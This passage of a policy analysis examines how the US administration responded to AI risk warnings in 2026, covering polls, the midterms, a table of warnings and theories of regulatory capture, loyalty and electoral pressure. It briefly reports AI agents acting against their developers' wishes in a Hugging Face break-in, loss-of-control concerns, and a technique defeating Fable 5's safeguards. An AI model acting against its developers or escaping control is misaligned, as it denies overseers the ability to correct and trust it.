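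Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of them work for companies that make it or invest in it. Anthropic has also benefited from people moving between government and industry, hiring former Biden officials such as Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI. The greater concern is that the administration drew so heavily on investors, whose returns depend on rapid growth, and so little on people who had worked on safety. The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher it had chosen to lead CAISI.

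### Voters and the midterms

Republican and Democratic voters disagree much less about AI than their leaders do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. Pew Research Center found that year that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Pew's survey, however, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with only 36 per cent of Democrats.

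Polls of this kind overstate the demand for any particular bill, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that safety matters. But they suggest that a Republican who voted for testing would run little risk with voters. The risk would come from Trump, who opposes most regulation, and from donors who could fund a challenger.

The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Discontent over the cost of living is enough to explain the result, so it should not be treated as a vote on AI. An AP-NORC poll in the weeks before had found that only 17 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the issue. But investors expected the result to affect the industry, and Reuters reported that fears of slower data-centre construction under the Democrats contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares two days after the election.

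From January 2027, a Democratic majority can choose committee chairs, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. It could demand the unpublished testing framework and the evidence against Fable 5 without waiting for the White House to cooperate. The Center for American Progress had already urged the next Congress to hold such hearings if this one would not. Democrats can also refuse to override state laws unless Republicans accept serious federal rules.

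Passing those rules will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need many Republican votes. Hawley, Kennedy and Obernolte are possible Republican votes because they have all put their names to safety bills. Schatz wanted the Senate to act in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

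## What decides whether a risk warning changes policy

In 2026 the administration heard warnings about AI from its own officials, AI companies, outside testers and members of Congress. It forced two models off the market about a day after one warning, and answered others with a request, a voluntary agreement or advice. The table compares the main warnings but leaves out the bills in Congress, none of which became law.

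| Warning | Who gave it | Kind of risk | Evidence | Company's standing with the administration | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's maker could disrupt military operations | Pentagon officials | Military supply chain | A four-page risk assessment, with no incident of sabotage | Anthropic: in open dispute | Supply chain risk designation and a government-wide ban, which a court blocked in part |
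| Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in major software | Anthropic | Misuse | Thousands of newly discovered flaws | Anthropic: suing the Pentagon, talking to the White House | Voluntary early-access order after eight weeks |
| Fable 5's safeguards have a hole | Amazon | Misuse | One technique, with output that weaker models could match | Anthropic: security agencies distrusted it | Export-control directive about a day later |
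| GPT-5.6 has "Mythos-like" skills | Officials, after OpenAI showed them the model | Misuse | Mainly OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI: good | Request for a staged release |
| AI agents can act against their developers' wishes | AI companies' staff and executives, METR and Redwood Research | Loss of control | Transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI: good. Anthropic: uneasy | Voluntary accord after ten weeks, and subpoenas |
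| Chinese open-weight models help hackers | CAISI, Anthropic and two House chairmen | Misuse | Government and company tests | Chinese developers: little to lose | Published warnings, and talk of a disclosure rule |
| Advanced chips help China's army and AI laboratories | Opponents of the sales | Military competition | China's shortage of computing power | Nvidia: close | Approved H200 sales for a 25 per cent share |

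Seven warnings are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. Three of them are about Anthropic, the same few officials dealt with most of them, and the shutdown of Fable 5 in June affected OpenAI's behavior two weeks later. They can still count against an explanation that predicts something that did not happen.

### Regulatory capture

If AI companies have captured policy, we would expect officials to ignore a warning whenever acting on it would cost the industry a lot. When officials do act, we would expect them to choose terms that the companies want or can easily accept.

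Trump dropped the May order after David Sacks objected, then signed it after the review was shortened from 90 days to 30. The White House accord leaves each company to police itself, and Nvidia got permission to sell the H200.

The shutdown of Fable 5 does not fit the theory that AI companies have captured the government, because Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks. Neither does the staged release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI publicly disliked. Amazon and at least five other firms contacted officials just before the shutdown, which could suggest that some companies had captured the government at the expense of others. But officials restricted OpenAI before Fable 5 was back, so the rivals' advantage did not last.

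In June, Just Security proposed a subtler version: large companies may prefer executive discretion to a law as long as they are confident of their access. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI released a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluations. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early if they hoped to become trusted partners. This is good evidence that companies expected to influence the terms, but executive discretion soon hurt two of the companies best placed to benefit from it.

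Research on capture mostly covers more formal channels. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to test whether companies practise "information capture", which means using a mass of technical material to gain control over regulators' decisions. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

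However, Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. They also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put most of its technical material. Older research they review found that businesses do have disproportionate influence on final rules. They cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture, since officials may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons.

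A bigger problem with applying this research to 2026 is that the administration made its main decisions about frontier models by executive order, letter and phone, and in meetings with invited companies. None of these left a public file of comments for researchers to count.

### Reward and punishment by loyalty

A second possibility is that the administration bases its response more on the company than on the risk. If so, it would treat a critic harshly and a friend mildly on similar evidence. Just Security described Trump's style of regulation as control over bottlenecks that lets him "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

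The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the strongest evidence for this view, and Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company. Nvidia's chip sales also fit, though several officials favoured them for other reasons. Officials also scrutinised Mythos more closely than GPT-5.5 in the spring, which fits the view too.

OpenAI's treatment is the main evidence against political loyalty as the explanation. Its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Trump's super PAC, yet officials restricted GPT-5.6 and the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic got its models back, commented on the draft testing framework and signed the accord at the White House. Loyalty seems to have affected how patient officials were and how much they believed a company's technical arguments, but it is much less useful for predicting which models they worried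 about.

Voters were not demanding a campaign against Anthropic. In an Axios Harris poll in May, three months after Trump publicly attacked the company, Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only one point, while Nvidia, Meta and X had become more popular with the right (Washington Times, 2026).

### Officials' judgment of what a model can do

Under this explanation, the administration acts for the reasons it gives. Security officials assess what a model can do, and the government acts when they think the model could seriously help an attacker, regardless of which company made it. If this is right, a more capable model should face tighter limits than a less capable one.

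This explanation fits the timing better than any other. The administration had no process for reviewing models until Mythos Preview appeared, and within three months it had restricted the next two models it considered comparable. The same explanation accounts for why OpenAI's good relations with the White House did not exempt the company.

Weaker models that could reproduce the results Amazon got with Fable 5 stayed on sale. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated more dangerous than GPT-5.6, with no publicly known government restriction. Officials may have reviewed Astra privately under the new framework and been satisfied with its safeguards, which would mean the framework was working well. They may instead have lost interest, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

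Chinese models are also a problem for a theory based on capability alone. The government did little more than publish warnings about GLM-5.3, because it could not recall the model. So fear of a capability explains official action only when officials also have the means to restrict it.

The Pentagon dispute lies outside this explanation altogether, since the department did not want less access to Claude's abilities.

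### The race with China

If competition with China decides whether a warning changes policy, officials can be expected to reject anything that slows American companies and restrict anything that helps Chinese ones. Trump's statements closely match this prediction. He cited the American lead when he cancelled the May signing and again in September when he rejected calls for a slowdown.

His government's actions don't fit well with the idea of a race with China. Shutting down Fable 5 and delaying GPT-5.6 slowed American companies, and the H200 sales helped Chinese ones. Lutnick's argument that the sales make China dependent on American chips could reconcile them with the race. But if the race can justify both selling the chips and refusing to sell them, it is of very little use for predicting what the government will do.

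Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, which can justify measures that people would not otherwise accept. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that equating American leadership in AI with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a choice among reasonable policies starts to look like a question of survival. Its evidence includes what companies told the government before the 2025 Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

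Those submissions show that companies used the language of security, but not that it changed anyone's decision. The paper also came out before officials used the same language to take a model off the market in 2026. National security can be an argument for speed, if the fear is falling behind China, or for control, if the fear is that Chinese spies will use an American model. So knowing that an official thinks about AI in those terms isn't enough to predict what the official will decide. It may be a better guide to procedure, since officials who see an emergency are less likely to wait for public comment.

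### Electoral pressure and partisan cues

Elected officials might simply follow voters. If so, the administration would probably act on the risks that worry the public, especially its own supporters, and do more as an election approaches.

Most voters wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that ended in July, found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported an April poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even when the question suggested that the United States might lose its lead.

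The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that wants the government to test models before release, asked 750 Republican voters in May about allowing such tests, and 77 per cent were in favour. The question told people that Trump was considering the plan, so the answers partly measure trust in him. Less than two weeks later, Trump refused to sign the plan.

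Electoral pressure does not easily explain that refusal, or why he opposed a slowdown in September, weeks before the midterms. The accord gave him something to show voters, but most of them would not have objected to a much stricter one.

Data centres are a better example of electoral pressure. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of adults who opposed a new data centre in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and the summer, and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Officials noticed this before the midterms. People can see a data centre and worry about their electricity bill, but few can tell whether a model is safe. Electoral pressure may therefore change AI policy, but mostly on issues that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

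In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and examined four debates over state AI laws. Early bills often won support from both parties because AI was not yet tied to existing partisan disputes and legislators listened to nonpartisan experts. Bipartisan support became harder to win as lobbyists organised and proposals got stricter. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted replied, and the study covered only bills that had passed, so it may have missed many of the most bitter arguments. Its data also end before ChatGPT made AI a national issue.

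In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This was probably because Trump now ran the government. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported that the parties were about equally worried about the technology itself by 2025, although Republicans had been about 15 points more likely to be worried in 2021 and 2023.

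Opinions about AI's economic effects are more divided. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers sorted people into four groups by what they thought AI would do to jobs, prices and products, and found that these beliefs correlated with party preference. Because the survey was conducted only once, it cannot show whether people took their views from politicians or already held them.

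Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, showing randomly chosen groups optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statements about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But the optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and only around 3 per cent of the whole sample signed one. A politician who starts a debate about AI could therefore change people's opinions and still lose activists, which may be why few had tried. The statements covered jobs and the economy and carried no party labels, so the experiment does not show how Republicans would react to Trump dismissing a warning about extinction.

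*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk 2,144 Americans out of misconceptions. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. If people treat human experts the same way, calling people who issue a warning "doomers" or "woke" could make the warning less persuasive without addressing its arguments. But the experiment did not test human experts, and the misconceptions had nothing to do with AI risk.

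### Why warnings about hacking worked faster

The administration's two main written responses were similar. The June order took eight weeks and the accord ten, and both were voluntary. The government's other actions differed more between the two risks. It responded to hacking by creating a clearinghouse, a classified test and a threshold, and it forced or pressed companies to restrict particular models. Its only comparable action on loss of control was the Federal Trade Commission's investigation.

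Better evidence explains only part of this. In April officials could check for themselves whether the software flaws Anthropic described existed, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. The Hugging Face attack, however, had happened, while Amazon had only shown how someone might misuse Fable 5. If officials had responded only to proof of danger, July should have alarmed them at least as much as June. Officials also did not need to settle how much worse such incidents could get before requiring companies to report them.

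Cost does not explain the gap very well either. The government understandably hesitated over a general slowdown, which would have been very expensive, but it also had cheap options. It could have asked Congress to make companies admit independent investigators after a serious incident, as OpenAI had done voluntarily for six days. This would have cost a large developer much less than three weeks without Fable 5.

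A better explanation is that some warnings reached agencies already equipped to act on them. The NSA knows how to judge a hacking tool, the cybersecurity agency CISA knows how to tell a hospital to repair its software, and the Commerce Department had export controls. Each could treat Mythos as a new version of a familiar problem. No agency with comparable staff and powers has the job of preventing AI systems from escaping their developers' control. The closest is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which ABC News described in November as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. The Federal Trade Commission's response supports this explanation. The commission had subpoena power and a reason to use it, and it acted on the incidents without waiting for a new policy.

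The response was weak because no suitable agency existed to handle the warnings, but that was partly a result of earlier choices. If Trump had kept an agency responsible for the risk of AI evading human control when he repealed Biden's order, officials might have been ready to take up the warnings in July, so the lack of an agency does not entirely excuse the weak response.

Who gave the warnings also mattered. The calls to slow down came largely from executives and their employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October, people close to the White House and Congress thought AI leaders were becoming a political liability, and insiders in both parties wanted them to keep quieter. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' argument that credible academics can keep both parties interested in a subject, while technology executives may provoke opposition.

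But the warning in April also came from Anthropic, and the Treasury secretary passed it on to bankers even though the company was suing the Pentagon. Officials could see that Mythos could find flaws without trusting Dario Amodei, but they would have had to take someone's word for where automated AI research might lead, and many of them did not trust him. Distrust of the source probably weakens a warning most when no government agency can check it.

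### The charge of fear-mongering

Sacks attributed the warnings to commercial motives. He made his accusation of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as adding that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Like Vance in Paris, Sacks argued that regulation favours large companies, but he also said that Anthropic was frightening legislators into regulating.

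Regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage, is a real mechanism. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is especially prone to it because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and regulators lack information, and that legislators who act hastily out of fear may make it worse. It describes companies promoting standards that resemble their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The paper's argument is about incentives, and it doesn't measure how often companies succeed.

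According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rebutted the claim and aligned his views with Vice President Vance's, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. These replies were politically sensible but beside the point, because a company can agree with the government about most things and still want a rule that hurts its rivals.

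A more convincing reply is that California's safety law and the Frontier Act mainly burden large developers, so they are poorly suited to keeping small firms out.

Although *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because companies could capture it, the paper offers some support for Anthropic. It observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats". This generalisation about older companies may not hold for Anthropic, but it weakens the assumption that companies usually gain from regulation by asking for it.

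Events in 2026 also count against the theory, because Anthropic's claims about Mythos probably contributed to the shutdown of its next model. This does not prove that the company never had a strategy, since a strategy can fail.

Sacks's criticism would apply better to the standards that leading companies are now writing together, such as the jailbreak scale and the accord's best practices, because startups have no guaranteed say in them. But the administration invited the companies to write the accord's practices, and Sacks praised the result.

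### The charge that money and access mute the warnings

Critics of the administration make the opposite accusation, that the industry's money and access keep officials from acting on warnings they would otherwise take seriously. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws "pointedly supported industry lobbyists" at the expense of people who had spent years trying to limit AI's harms. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, published a day before the accord, Gold (2026) expected the visiting chief executives to be celebrated rather than reprimanded. They soon had lunch at the White House.

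Sacks's phone call in May is the clearest example of access to the president changing a decision, but its main lasting effect was a shorter review. Access seems to have mattered more for chip sales, where Huang could argue for his company in person and the people worried about China's army had less to offer the president.

The theory is worse at explaining the response to warnings about loss of control, because many of the people who gave them were also rich and had access. Amodei and Sam Altman run two of the most valuable companies in the world. The industry's election money also went to both sides. If spending decided policy, the opponents of regulation would have had the advantage because they spent more, but that does not explain why they failed to prevent the restrictions in June.

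It is more plausible that industry influence is strongest where no agency is pushing for a different policy. Bessent and the security officials revived the plan to review models' hacking skills after Trump had rejected it. Nobody of similar rank is known to have pushed for binding rules on loss of control, so the companies and the White House could settle on a form of oversight that put very little burden on either.

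The midterm results may change this, because the committees of a Democratic Congress could give the warnings the official sponsor they lacked. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.

Influence can also work before a warning reaches the public. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed their staff's concerns months before the break-in. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have a reason to be careful about criticising the government. The government's testers do too, now that they report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).
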